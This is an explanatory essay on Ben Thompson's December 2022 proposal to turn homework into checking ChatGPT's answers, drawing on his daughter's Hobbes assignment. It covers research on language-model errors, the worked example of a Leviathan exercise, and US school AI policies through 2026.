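# Ben Thompson's "AI Homework" (December 2022): ChatGPT's errors, and homework as checking AI answers

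## ChatGPT's first week and the wrong answer about Hobbes

The technology analyst Ben Thompson published *AI Homework* on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He starts the essay with a wrong answer that the chatbot gave him about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and argues that schools should let students use such systems and teach them to check and correct the answers. The essay appeared in Stratechery, his subscription newsletter on the business of technology. Thompson began the newsletter as a blog while he worked at Microsoft and has written it full-time since 2014. The founders of the newsletter platform Substack have called him a major inspiration.

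ChatGPT is a chat interface to a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model answers a question piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. OpenAI trained the model further using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers roughly as the trainers would, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its answers scored higher.

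This training rewards answers that people rate highly, which can include false ones. The first limitation OpenAI listed for ChatGPT was that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". One reason the company gave was that the reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth to check answers against.

Thompson wrongly told readers that the model underneath ChatGPT was "the two-year old GPT-3". According to OpenAI's announcement, it was a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. The mistake is easy to make, since VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* also placed the newer series within the GPT-3 family. It matters a little to his account of that week, because he thought the explosion of public interest came mostly from ChatGPT being free and easy to use, given that the technology was old.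 Price and ease of use surely mattered, but the model was also better than the one he named.

### The trial of Napoleon

On the evening of ChatGPT's release, a Wednesday, Thompson's daughter was preparing for "The Trial of Napoleon" in her European history class. She was playing Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, as a witness for the defence. She asked her father for help, and he put the question to ChatGPT. The reply attributed the separation of powers to Hobbes, with supporting evidence and a citation to his work. Thompson described the answer as confident and "completely wrong".

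Thompson was right that Hobbes opposed dividing a sovereign's powers. In the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes listed those powers, including making law, judging disputes, commanding the army and raising money, and called them "incommunicable and inseparable". He argued that a ruler who gives away the army keeps the courts in vain, because nobody will carry out their judgments, and that a ruler who gives away taxation keeps the army in vain. He blamed the English Civil War on the opinion that these powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the House of Commons. In a later chapter, on what causes states to collapse, he wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other".

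Hobbes rejected limits on the sovereign for a related reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out as a regress. If a government has limits, someone must judge whether it has overstepped them. If that judge has limits too, someone must judge the judge, and so on, until the chain reaches an authority without limits, which is the absolute sovereign. A student who used ChatGPT's version in class would have tended to help the prosecution, since a belief in divided power is hard to use in defence of a man who made himself emperor.

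Thompson slightly misstated Hobbes's view when he wrote that, for Hobbes, the only workable alternative to anarchy was to vest absolute power in a monarch. Hobbes did prefer monarchy, and argued at some length that a king's private interest coincides with the public's and that a king cannot disagree with himself as an assembly can. But he allowed people to confer their power "upon one man, or upon one assembly of men", and he counted democracy and aristocracy as genuine commonwealths that differ from monarchy in convenience and not in power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his grounds for preferring a king as mild and pragmatic. ChatGPT's answer was still wrong, because Hobbes insisted on undivided authority, whoever held it. Checks and balances belong, as Thompson told his readers, to Hobbes's younger contemporary John Locke, who wanted to split the executive from the legislature,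 and to Montesquieu, whose scheme added a judiciary and reached the US Constitution through James Madison.

Thompson guessed that ChatGPT's error about Hobbes came from other people's homework. Writers almost always mention Hobbes and Locke together, so Locke's argument for the separation of powers probably appears near the words "Hobbes" and "Leviathan" in many school assignments online, and some of these were probably in the training text.

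Later research makes the guess more plausible. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that come from strong associations. For example, the names Barack Obama and Chicago occur together so often that a model can use the link to correctly complete a sentence about where Obama studied, and also to state falsely that he was born there. The researchers gave 12,293 factual questions to LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, and then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the answer appears. If blocking changed the output a great deal, the wrong answer had depended on an association with the name. Of 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 were of this kind. They made up 14 percent of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent of those about the least popular. Hobbes is famous and often mentioned with Locke, so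 the guess fits this pattern, but the study doesn't show what happened inside ChatGPT that Wednesday.

### A sum, ten primes and a pretend computer

Thompson then tried arithmetic. He asked for 4,839 + 3,948 - 45, which is 8,742, and ChatGPT got it wrong. He admitted that he had to work a little to make it fail, because ChatGPT did much better at sums than the base GPT-3 model, which got even three-digit addition wrong most of the time. (Later models can pass such a sum to calculator software.) Yet ChatGPT correctly listed the first ten prime numbers, which are harder to work out than the sum. Thompson's explanation was that ChatGPT had worked out neither answer. The list of primes appears in many places on the internet, and his arbitrary sum presumably does not.

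His third example came from Jonas Degrave, who had posted it on his blog Engraved and credited the idea to Frederic Besse. Degrave told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the text window where a user types commands, and to reply only with what the terminal would show. ChatGPT printed a plausible directory, and Degrave then created a file of jokes and read it back. When he entered a short Python program for the first ten primes, ChatGPT gave the right numbers in about 10 seconds, compared with 30 on his laptop.

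No such computer existed. On the day Thompson's essay appeared, Willison (2022) noted the post and described Degrave as getting ChatGPT to "hallucinate" replies from imagined versions of itself. Hallucination has become the usual word for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The imitation was good enough that the pretend machine reported a real version of the software library PyTorch, 1.12.1, a detail that Thompson did not quote. That version dates from August 2022, although by Degrave's account the training data stopped in September 2021.

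Thompson considered the primes from the pretend computer a best guess, but one so likely to be right that the exchange felt like using a real computer. The same process had produced the incorrect sum. Someone who sees only the output can't tell a memorised fact from a lucky guess or a mistake.

### Why a language model is unlike a calculator

Thompson thought the calculator, the obvious precedent for ChatGPT's effect on homework, was misleading. Once students had calculators, teachers asked them to show their work. That was enough, he argued in Stratechery, because a calculator is deterministic. It follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same sum. There is one way to reach the right answer, and a student who can show it has learned what the exercise was meant to teach. ChatGPT's output is probabilistic. It comes from a statistical model of which bits of language go together,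 and it may be wrong.

"Show your work" also fails against ChatGPT for a simpler reason, which Thompson doesn't state. An ordinary calculator gives a result without steps, so a teacher can ask for steps that the calculator can't supply. A language model writes prose, which is the work a teacher asks for in an essay on Hobbes. The answer Thompson's daughter got already included the claim, the evidence and the citation. Asking for the work would also fail against a program that wrote the same faultless essay every time, so chance isn't the reason it fails. Thompson uses the word "probabilistic" to make a separate point, that people can trust a calculator's answers but not ChatGPT's.

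The word does not quite fit that point either. Chance enters a language model's answers at one step, sampling, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can turn the randomness off by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable piece. Commercial services still varied somewhat at that setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of this variation to how a server groups many users' requests into batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can change the total. The SGLang software removes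 this effect as well. A language model run that way is deterministic in the same sense as a calculator, but if its most probable answer about Hobbes is wrong, it will give that wrong answer every time.

This happens even with the randomness left on. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly at temperature zero and asked each one 15 more times with sampling. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Methods that detect mistakes by checking whether a model's answers agree with each other did about as well as chance on self-consistent errors, and sometimes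 worse.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its answers were perfectly predictable and exactly half were right.

So a calculator is trustworthy because it carries out a correct procedure for addition, whatever the numbers, and its answers repeat as a result. Thompson's contrast holds if "deterministic" means following a correct procedure, and his examples suggest that he meant this. But a student who takes the word literally could wrongly conclude that getting the same reply from ChatGPT a second time counts as a check. Asking a different model is somewhat better. When Tan and colleagues took the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong, a larger Llama model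 consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of them.

### Whether a model has a record of right and wrong

Thompson also wrote that ChatGPT "doesn't have any internal record of right and wrong". He was right if he meant that the program doesn't look up facts in a list marked true or false, and OpenAI's remark about the missing source of truth supports this. But if he meant that nothing inside a language model tracks whether its answers are correct, the claim was already doubtful when he wrote it.

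Five months earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model with 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, then showed it some of its own answers and asked for the probability that a particular one was true. It gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, and its accuracy was higher on the questions where it put that probability above one half than on the full set. The method worked best when the prompt included worked examples, and a version of the model trained to predict which questions it could answer gave unreliable probabilities on unfamiliar kinds of task.

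In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes and predict whether its answer is right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their probe for a Mistral model scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics when it read the activity at the words of the answer. In some cases the activity favoured the correct answer while the model kept producing a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model ranks the right answer perfectly but hardly ever writes it, even over many attempts.

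Two findings are reasons to discount some of this. The probes that Orgad and colleagues built did not carry over between tasks that need different skills, so they had not found one general signal for truth. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. But Villuri and colleagues' own experiment left out that clue, and the probes still found a real signal. In the model that always answered yes, a probe told valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96. Most of that information had reached the model's final scores for "yes" and "no", but a strong lean towards "yes" outweighed it. Correcting the lean with a single number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

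On errors like the one about Hobbes, Thompson was closer to the truth than these results suggest. Cheang and colleagues argue that the internal signal mostly shows whether a model is drawing on something it has absorbed about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. On that account, a confident mix-up of two famous names looks much like correct recall inside the model. In LLaMA, detection methods scored about 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association behind them, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that came from one, at worst no better than chance. A model trained to decline to answer showed the same gap. It refused 82 percent of the time where there was no such association and 33 percent where there was one.

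All of these experiments used models other than ChatGPT, most of them far smaller. Someone using ChatGPT in December 2022 also couldn't see any of this activity. Thompson's daughter had only a fluent paragraph with a citation in it. Thompson wrote that "The skill here is in catching it when it gets it wrong", and went on to design homework around that skill.

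## Thompson's proposal: homework that consists of checking AI answers

Thompson argues for this kind of homework in five steps, starting with a website for programmers and ending with a claim about free societies.

1. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. By the time Thompson wrote, its moderators had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT, and he quoted their notice at length. People were posting thousands of these answers, which took almost no effort to produce, usually looked right and were often wrong. Many of those posting had neither the expertise nor the will to check them first. Finding the fault often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject, and the volunteers who did this work couldn't keep up. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported that users who broke the rule faced sanctions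 even if their posts were otherwise acceptable.

2. Thompson concluded that a language model is bad at giving answers people can rely on and good at giving them a starting point to correct. He borrowed a method from the blogger Noah Smith and roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher. Smith and roon, in *Generative AI*, called it the "sandwich" workflow. A person has an idea and writes a prompt, the AI produces a menu of options, and the person picks one, edits it and adds finishing touches. Smith imagined writing his columns this way, from a list of bullet points that the AI would turn into paragraphs in his own style.

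3. The person's role is therefore to be an editor and not an "interrogator", Thompson's word for someone who asks a question and takes the reply as the answer.

4. Schools should teach that role, using what Thompson called Zero Trust Homework. A school acquires an AI software suite and expects students to use it for their answers "about Hobbes or anything else". The software records every answer it generates, so that teachers can see at once that a student didn't use a different system. It is frequently wrong, sometimes by accident and often on purpose. Thompson didn't set out a marking scheme, but the skill he wanted the assignment to exercise was verifying the answers, so that a student becomes "a verifier and an editor, instead of a regurgitator".

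5. The skill is useful outside school too, because people on the internet also state falsehoods with great confidence. Thompson called verifying and editing the only systematic response to misinformation that is compatible with a free society, and concluded that nobody should ban AI for students "or anyone else". The one-line summary in Stratechery's *December 2022* (2022) likewise recommends this training "for everyone".

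The sandwich suits an illustrator better than a student. One of Smith and roon's examples was a picture of a space adventurer riding a giant rabbit on Mars. The artist who asks for it knows what she wants, can see when the hands are wrong, and decides whether the result is good. A student who asks what Hobbes thought doesn't know the answer yet, and it doesn't depend on her preferences. In DLTJ's *Issue 93*, the library technologist Peter Murray read Thompson's homework as an "essay sandwich" in which students also learn to write a good prompt. Thompson described only what the student does with the answer and didn't mention prompts.

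### A Hobbes assignment, worked through

Thompson gave no sample assignment, but the error his daughter encountered could be the basis for one. Suppose a student asks the school's software whether Hobbes wanted to divide the powers of government. The software answers with three claims about *Leviathan*, the last of which is a planted error. It says that people set up a government by making a covenant with one another, that without a power over them all they would live in a condition of war, and that Hobbes therefore wanted separate bodies to raise taxes, command the army and make laws, so that none could become a tyrant.

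The student has to check all three against the book. The chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* supports the first two. A later chapter in Part II of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes lists the diseases that kill a state, contradicts the third. He describes a government in which an assembly controls taxation, one man commands the army, and lawmaking needs the consent of both and of a third party. This is almost exactly the arrangement that the software said Hobbes wanted, but he calls it "not one independent Common-wealth, but three independent Factions" and compares it to a man with another man growing out of his side. A corrected sentence might read: "Hobbes wanted one sovereign to hold all these powers, because he thought that separate holders would become factions and could start a civil war."

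In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes lets the sovereign give away some lesser powers, such as coining money, and appoint magistrates. A hurried student could still take this as support for the planted error, but a sovereign who appoints a judge delegates power without dividing it. The student could also overcorrect, as Thompson did, and write that Hobbes required a king.

A teacher could give separate marks for finding the false claim, citing the passage that contradicts it, explaining the contradiction, and writing a correction that goes no further than the text. Leaving the two true claims alone should also earn a mark, since otherwise a student could do well by calling everything false. For the same reason, some answers should contain no planted error.

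Accidental errors make marking harder because, unlike the planted ones, they aren't on any list. A student who finds one has done exactly what Thompson wanted, but the teacher can only confirm the error by checking *Leviathan*.

### Where the name comes from

"Zero trust" is a term from computer security, which Thompson had already applied to news in *Zero Trust Information*, a Stratechery essay of 11 March 2020. Companies used to protect their networks with a firewall that blocked every device outside it and trusted every device inside, an approach known as castle-and-moat. An intruder who got through could reach everything, and employees working from home needed a special connection to reach anything. A zero trust network treats everyone as a possible threat. It checks each person, usually by a password and a trusted device, and then gives access only to the files or applications that person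 may use.

Thompson argued that societies, too, had long guarded information with castles and moats, first through the Catholic Church and later through the press. The internet let anyone publish, so gatekeepers could no longer keep falsehoods out, and individuals would have to verify things themselves. In return they would get valuable information that gatekeepers might have held back. His main example was Trevor Bedford of the Seattle Flu Study, who wrote on Twitter on 1 March 2020 that genetic sequencing strongly suggested the coronavirus had been spreading undetected in Washington State for six weeks. Federal officials had told the study's team to stop testing. The example is a good argument for letting anyone publish, but it doesn't illustrate individual verification well, because few of Bedford's readers could check a viral genome. Most of those who acted on his message must have relied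 on his expertise.

The analogy also reverses people's role, since a zero trust network verifies people, while Thompson wanted people to verify claims. He saw this gap, and in Stratechery's *Defining Information*, published the following week, he asked what could replace the password and the trusted device. He answered with rules of thumb for different types of information. Readers should be alert to early reports of something new and tolerate a lot of uncertainty about them, but they should accept much less uncertainty about established facts, because "either something is verifiably known or it isn't". These rules help a reader decide how much to doubt a claim, but they don't establish whether it is true. In the Hobbes assignment, students would do that by checking the text of *Leviathan*.

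In *AI Homework*, Thompson admitted a mistake in the first of these essays, published on Stratechery in 2020. He had drawn all published information as a bell curve, with as much misinformation at one end as valuable information at the other. He now wrote that there is far more misinformation, because it is cheaper to produce. He was being hard on himself, since the 2020 essay had already said that the curve was only an illustration and that misinformation was "obviously" greater in volume. Readers complained about the graph despite these caveats.

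He made a more serious concession a year later, in Stratechery's *A Pandemic Year, Coronavirus and Information, Zeynep Tufekci Cuts Through* (2021). He wrote that he had underestimated "the overwhelming amount of garbage everywhere", and thought that social media had been mostly worthless as a source since the day the first essay appeared. AI makes text even easier to produce. This makes checking more valuable, but it also makes it harder to believe that individuals can do all of it themselves.

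### Whether young people already verify for themselves

Thompson was optimistic because he thought young people were already learning to do this. In 2020 he wrote that, on "all available evidence", young people in particular were "figuring out the importance of individual verification", and he quoted this again in *AI Homework*. He supported the claim with a passage from a study for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

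The study was *How Young People Consume News and The Implications For Mainstream Media*, published in 2019 by the consultancy Flamingo. Flamingo tracked the phones of 20 people aged 18 to 35 in Britain and the United States for two weeks, and interviewed 16 of them. Participants saw fake news as a nuisance and felt able to deal with it themselves. The researchers didn't find the crisis of trust they had often heard about.

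In the sentence after the passage Thompson quotes, Flamingo called concerns about young people's ability to spot fake news "well grounded", but added that young people were actively trying to spot it. They mostly looked at who had published a story. One participant would assume that anything from the *New York Times*, Bloomberg or the *Washington Post* was credible, and another had cut back to fewer outlets, all traditional ones. This is a sensible way to save time, but it relies on the gatekeepers Thompson thought people would have to do without. Sixteen interviews about habits and attitudes also can't establish how well a generation checks facts.

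The two other studies he mentioned found that social media exposed people to more viewpoints than offline news did, and that political polarisation was greatest among older people who used the internet least. Neither finding is about verification. The publisher's name may also have become a less useful guide since then. Reuters Institute's *Young people and the news* (2026) reports that young people use more platforms than older groups do and want news from personalities who feel intimate and authentic. The proposal doesn't depend on this weak evidence, and the weakness partly supports it, since students who already verified everything would hardly need homework in it.

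### Whether a beginner can check the answer

Students may know too little to do the checking Thompson proposes. In his own first example, Stack Overflow's moderators wrote that finding a bad answer often took "at least some subject matter expertise", and a student doing homework usually has very little. Education Next's *Hot Takes on AI and Education* makes the same point about calculators, saying that students who haven't practised arithmetic until it is automatic have trouble spotting errors, whatever tools they use. If the old homework built the knowledge that checking requires, students may be unable to check AI answers once a school replaces it.

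Thompson could reply that checking a claim often takes less knowledge than producing it. The student in the Hobbes assignment can start without knowing *Leviathan*, as long as she notices that the software has made a claim about the book, finds the relevant chapter and understands it. A teacher can also plant errors that fit what the class has studied, and students who know that errors are likely will read more carefully than someone who copies a reply from a forum. They might even learn more about Hobbes than from the usual essay, which Thompson described as a regurgitation of what people have written a million times before.

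The reply works when a source settles the question and the student can find and understand it. It doesn't help much when an essay leaves out the most important point or makes a weak argument that isn't false, because there is no passage to look up. Even in the easy case, the student has to understand seventeenth-century prose and tell delegated power from divided power. So checking AI answers makes more sense as homework after a class has studied a subject than as a way of first learning it. Finding out how often students catch AI errors takes experiments, which researchers ran only later.

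### The record and the compulsory software

The school's software records its own output, not what a student does on her phone. She could paste the software's answer into ChatGPT, ask which claim is false and which passage refutes it, and hand in the result, and the record would look perfect. Planted errors are especially easy to catch this way, because the school's software could have given the right answer, and another model of similar ability probably can too.

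A teacher can get round this by having students do the checking in class, or by asking each of them to open *Leviathan* and explain the passage aloud. But then the supervision prevents cheating, and the record adds little. The record still lets the teacher see which draft each student started from and what she changed, without having to guess who used AI. Stack Overflow's moderators did have to guess, since their ban covered any user they believed had used ChatGPT. The ban still seems to have had some effect. *Unraveling the Impact*, which compared Stack Overflow with Reddit, found that users wrote answers differently after the ban. Policing AI text remained contentious, and the site's moderators later went on strike over a company policy that they called "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content", as Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated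 Content Guidelines* reported.

The compulsory software also seems inconsistent with the end of Thompson's essay, where he recommends "choosing Locke and Montesquieu over Hobbes", meaning trusting individuals to sort through abundant information instead of controlling it from the top. In his classroom, the school picks the only permitted AI, records what it writes and decides which falsehoods students will see. This is closer to Hobbes, who gave the sovereign the right to decide who examines books before publication, and who warned in Part II of *Leviathan* against letting people under a monarchy read Greek and Roman histories without the "correctives of discreet Masters".

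In Thompson's defence, a driving school also controls the car and the route, but it aims to produce drivers who need no instructor. His students may check the software against any book or website, and they succeed by showing that the official answer is wrong. Hobbes would hardly have wanted subjects to challenge authority in this way. The defence depends on whether students can overturn the teacher's list of planted errors by citing a passage in *Leviathan*. That would bring the exercise much closer to what Thompson said he wanted, because if the list is final, students learn to guess what the authority has in mind. Locke and Montesquieu would presumably also have wanted someone to check the company that supplies the software.

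### Writing as a way of learning to think

Thompson called it futile to demand that students write essays themselves, and treated the loss as small. Devereaux (2023), a historian writing in *Collections*, was not convinced that ChatGPT would improve learning at all. The case for keeping the essay is that a student often works out what she thinks by writing it down. Education Next quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who compares writing's value for the mind to that of walking for the body, and lists what an essay makes a student do: develop a thesis, build an argument, assemble evidence and anticipate how a reader will respond. By contrast, Smith and roon, writing about their own trade, thought that much of nonfiction writing was finding new ways to phrase sentences, a boring part that AI could take over once the writer had decided what to say. That may be true of a columnist with years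 of practice, but a student is still learning how to decide what to say.

School essays often failed to teach this anyway. The marketing writer Seth Godin pointed out on Seth's Blog that a teacher with 30 essays to mark might give each one five minutes, and that students earned more points for good typing and clear sentences than for thinking deeply or changing their minds. Homework that consists of checking AI answers could demand more thought. A student who explains why Hobbes's three factions refute the software's claim has to write a short argument from evidence, and the teacher can mark the reasoning.

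But the student is responding to a thesis the software generated, so she never has to find one of her own or discover halfway through a draft that it doesn't hold up. Thompson wanted students to edit AI text into "something true or beautiful", and a student who rewrote the draft thoroughly enough might get that practice. Catching planted errors alone would not provide it, so a teacher who adopted his homework would still need to assign some essays that students write from scratch.

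## How schools responded, and the essay's part in the debate, 2022 to 2026

*AI Homework* ranked first by page views among the site's articles in Thompson's year-end review in Stratechery (2022), although it came out in December and most of the other 32 free weekly articles had been available for months longer. He gave no figures, and the ranking doesn't show how many teachers or school officials saw the essay.

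The readers who left a record were mostly interested in ChatGPT as a product. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball and hosts a podcast with Thompson, linked to the essay on the day it appeared. Gruber (2022) quoted the passage that attributes ChatGPT's sudden popularity to its being free and easy to use, and added that he was struggling to come up with anything beyond "Wow". Four days later Thompson and James Allworth recorded *Episode 197 — ChatGPT (at Normal Speed)* (2022) of their podcast Exponent. They included the essay in the episode's links, but their announced subject was AI's effect on white-collar work. In January, Ben Thompson also discussed ChatGPT with the journalist Derek Thompson in The Ringer's *How AI Could Change Apple and Google, Writing and Music* (2023), which was advertised as covering generative AI and the big technology companies.

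These readers had understood the essay. In his year-end review, Thompson described homework as "a way to discuss" verifying and editing information in general. His subscribers follow the technology business, and few are teachers.

Peter Murray, the library technologist who called the proposal an "essay sandwich", took up the classroom idea in DLTJ. He placed it directly after a much gloomier article from The Atlantic, *The End of High-School English*, by the teacher Daniel Herman. Herman had given ChatGPT a writing prompt from his own classes and got a better essay than his students had written. He thought the program might mean the end of writing assignments, and perhaps of writing as "a teachable skill". Thompson thought most such essays were regurgitation and that much less would be lost.

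Others were making similar arguments that month. Three days before Herman's article, Stephen Marche wrote in The Atlantic that the college essay was dead. The writing teacher John Warner replied that ChatGPT couldn't kill anything worth preserving. Ethan and Lilach Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania came closest to Thompson's idea with assignments in which students critique AI writing, though these needed no special school software.

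### New York's block and the case against it

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked it on its devices and networks in January 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. Klein (2023) reported in Education Week that New York added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube, and that officials cited concerns about cheating.

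Jenna Lyle, a spokesperson for the district, also gave an educational reason, saying that ChatGPT might provide quick and easy answers but "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Thompson thought its unreliable answers could build those skills, but only if students checked them. The block was poorly suited to homework, since students could still open ChatGPT on a phone at home.

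Kevin Roose made this objection in the New York Times on 12 January, under a headline in favour of teaching with ChatGPT instead of banning it in schools. Penn Today's *Don't ban ChatGPT in schools. Teach with it* featured a remark by Ethan Mollick, who thought teachers had to adjust because these tools wouldn't get less capable in the next few years.

Angela Duckworth, a psychologist, and Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist, made a fuller case against bans in the Los Angeles Times' *Don't ban chatbots in classrooms*. They expected students to find ways around any ban and doubted that schools would win the resulting arms race. They distinguished knowing (committing facts to memory) from thinking (applying reason to those facts). They wrote that students need to get better at choosing questions and fact-checking the answers, because a chatbot can answer any question fluently but is often wrong.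 Their main practical suggestion, which came from the writer John McPhee, was for teachers to require and assess four drafts of an essay, with comments between drafts from the teacher, other students or even a chatbot.

That resembles Thompson's view, but Duckworth and Ungar disagreed with him on two points. They hoped AI would be to essay writing what calculators are to calculus, a comparison Thompson thought misleading. They also wanted students to keep writing essays, because "writing is thinking", but Thompson thought it was futile to demand this.

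The closest match came on 25 January from Charles Ungerleider, an emeritus professor at the University of British Columbia. In *Artificial intelligence will change education but the sky is not falling*, Ungerleider (2023) proposed requiring students to use the chatbot for a first draft, then cite at least two credible, independent sources for each claim, and find and repair the gaps in the draft's argument. His example was a paragraph a chatbot had written for him, which asserted that AI could "revolutionize" teaching. He would expect a student to ask for evidence of radical change, because its examples looked like improvements to what schools already did.

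Ungerleider's version avoids some of the difficulties in Thompson's. Students must support every claim, so the teacher doesn't need planted errors, and nobody can do well by calling everything false. Students also look for gaps, which lets them catch a weak argument that contains no false statements. But finding two sources for every claim is a lot of work, so a teacher would probably have to keep the drafts short. Ungerleider also thought schools should stop giving homework, so he presumably had classwork in mind.

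### Whether the essay framed the debate

Neither the Los Angeles Times op-ed nor Ungerleider's article mentions Thompson or includes his more unusual ideas, such as the planted errors, the compulsory software that records every answer, or the name Zero Trust Homework. One would expect to see some of these if the writers had taken their ideas from him. They share his advice to check the answers, but anyone who had used ChatGPT for an hour, or read OpenAI's own warning about wrong answers, could have thought of that.

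The debate also covered much more than the essay did. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in education*, collected 247,484 English-language tweets about ChatGPT and education from December 2022 to March 2023. They used software to pick out the 70,318 negative ones and group them by topic. The worries fell into five categories: academic integrity, effects on learning and skills, the limits of what ChatGPT could do, policy and social concerns, and jobs. Thompson's starting point, the confident wrong answer, belongs mainly in the category of ChatGPT's limits. Klein reported that cheating was the concern behind New York's block, but Thompson said little about it beyond the recording software.

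Thompson's idea of the student as an editor became common, though not everyone who described it recommended it. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, describes students who no longer compose their own writing and are getting used to editing and correcting a chatbot's output. She considers this a loss because the students no longer think about an audience, search for information or develop the key points.

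There is little evidence that *AI Homework* framed the debate about schools. The essay was early and popular, and it may have influenced people who never cited it, but no known school guidance or research paper credits it. Similar proposals from the same weeks seem to be independent responses to ChatGPT.

### From the reversal to the traffic light

New York City lifted its block in May 2023. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, said the original decision came from a knee-jerk fear that overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. In August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was also considering a more permissive policy. By October New York had announced an Artificial Intelligence Policy Lab, and Klein (2023), in *180 Degree Turn*, reported that the district now wanted to lead in making policy on AI use.

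Thompson had advised schools not to ban AI, and for the next three years most of them didn't. The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026) reports that Chicago, Denver and Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina published AI playbooks, and that Ohio adopted statewide rules. But a school can permit AI without asking students to check its answers, and New York took a long time to decide even what to permit.

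In March 2026, more than three years after Thompson's essay, the country's largest school district released preliminary guidelines based on a traffic light. *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) gave translation as an example of a green use, assigning grades as a red one and research as a yellow one. Almost everything students might do with AI was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools* reported that officials were still working out whether and how students could use AI for homework, the question Thompson had started from.

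Parents objected strongly to the draft. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that it had "missed the mark", put it on hold, and paused software purchases over the summer.

### The Brookings report

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, which gave critics of AI in schools a prominent source. According to Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands*, its researchers interviewed hundreds of educators, parents and students, examined more than 400 research articles, and ran a Delphi panel, which gathers expert opinion over several rounds. The material covered 50 countries.

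They concluded that the risks of using generative AI in education currently outweigh the benefits. Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) quotes their warning that it can "undermine children's foundational development" and their description of the damage so far as "daunting" but "fixable". They called the study a premortem, an attempt to work out how something might fail while there is still time to prevent it.

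Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praised the report's breadth but objected that the researchers hadn't systematically weighed the evidence or made clear who should carry out their 12 recommendations. This matters when people use the headline finding to judge a particular assignment. A student who has a chatbot write her essay and a student who checks a chatbot's claims against *Leviathan* are both using generative AI, and a single verdict on the technology doesn't distinguish between them. One of the report's three priorities was AI literacy, so its conclusion isn't simply that schools should keep AI out.

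### The moratoriums of September 2026

New York and Los Angeles both returned to restrictions on 2 September 2026. Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that software now blocked all generative AI tools on Los Angeles students' school laptops and tablets. The one-year moratorium covers an estimated 378,000 students of all ages. It surprised some district officials, and parents who had come to a committee meeting to ask for a ban had to rewrite their speeches. Merod (2026) explains in *A summer of AI bans in schools* that the pressure for restrictions in both cities came from local groups of parents, teachers and other residents.

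New York's policy is less sweeping. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), students may not use generative AI in school from preschool through eighth grade, when they are about 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system's students, for the 2026–27 school year, with exceptions for students with disabilities and English learners. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

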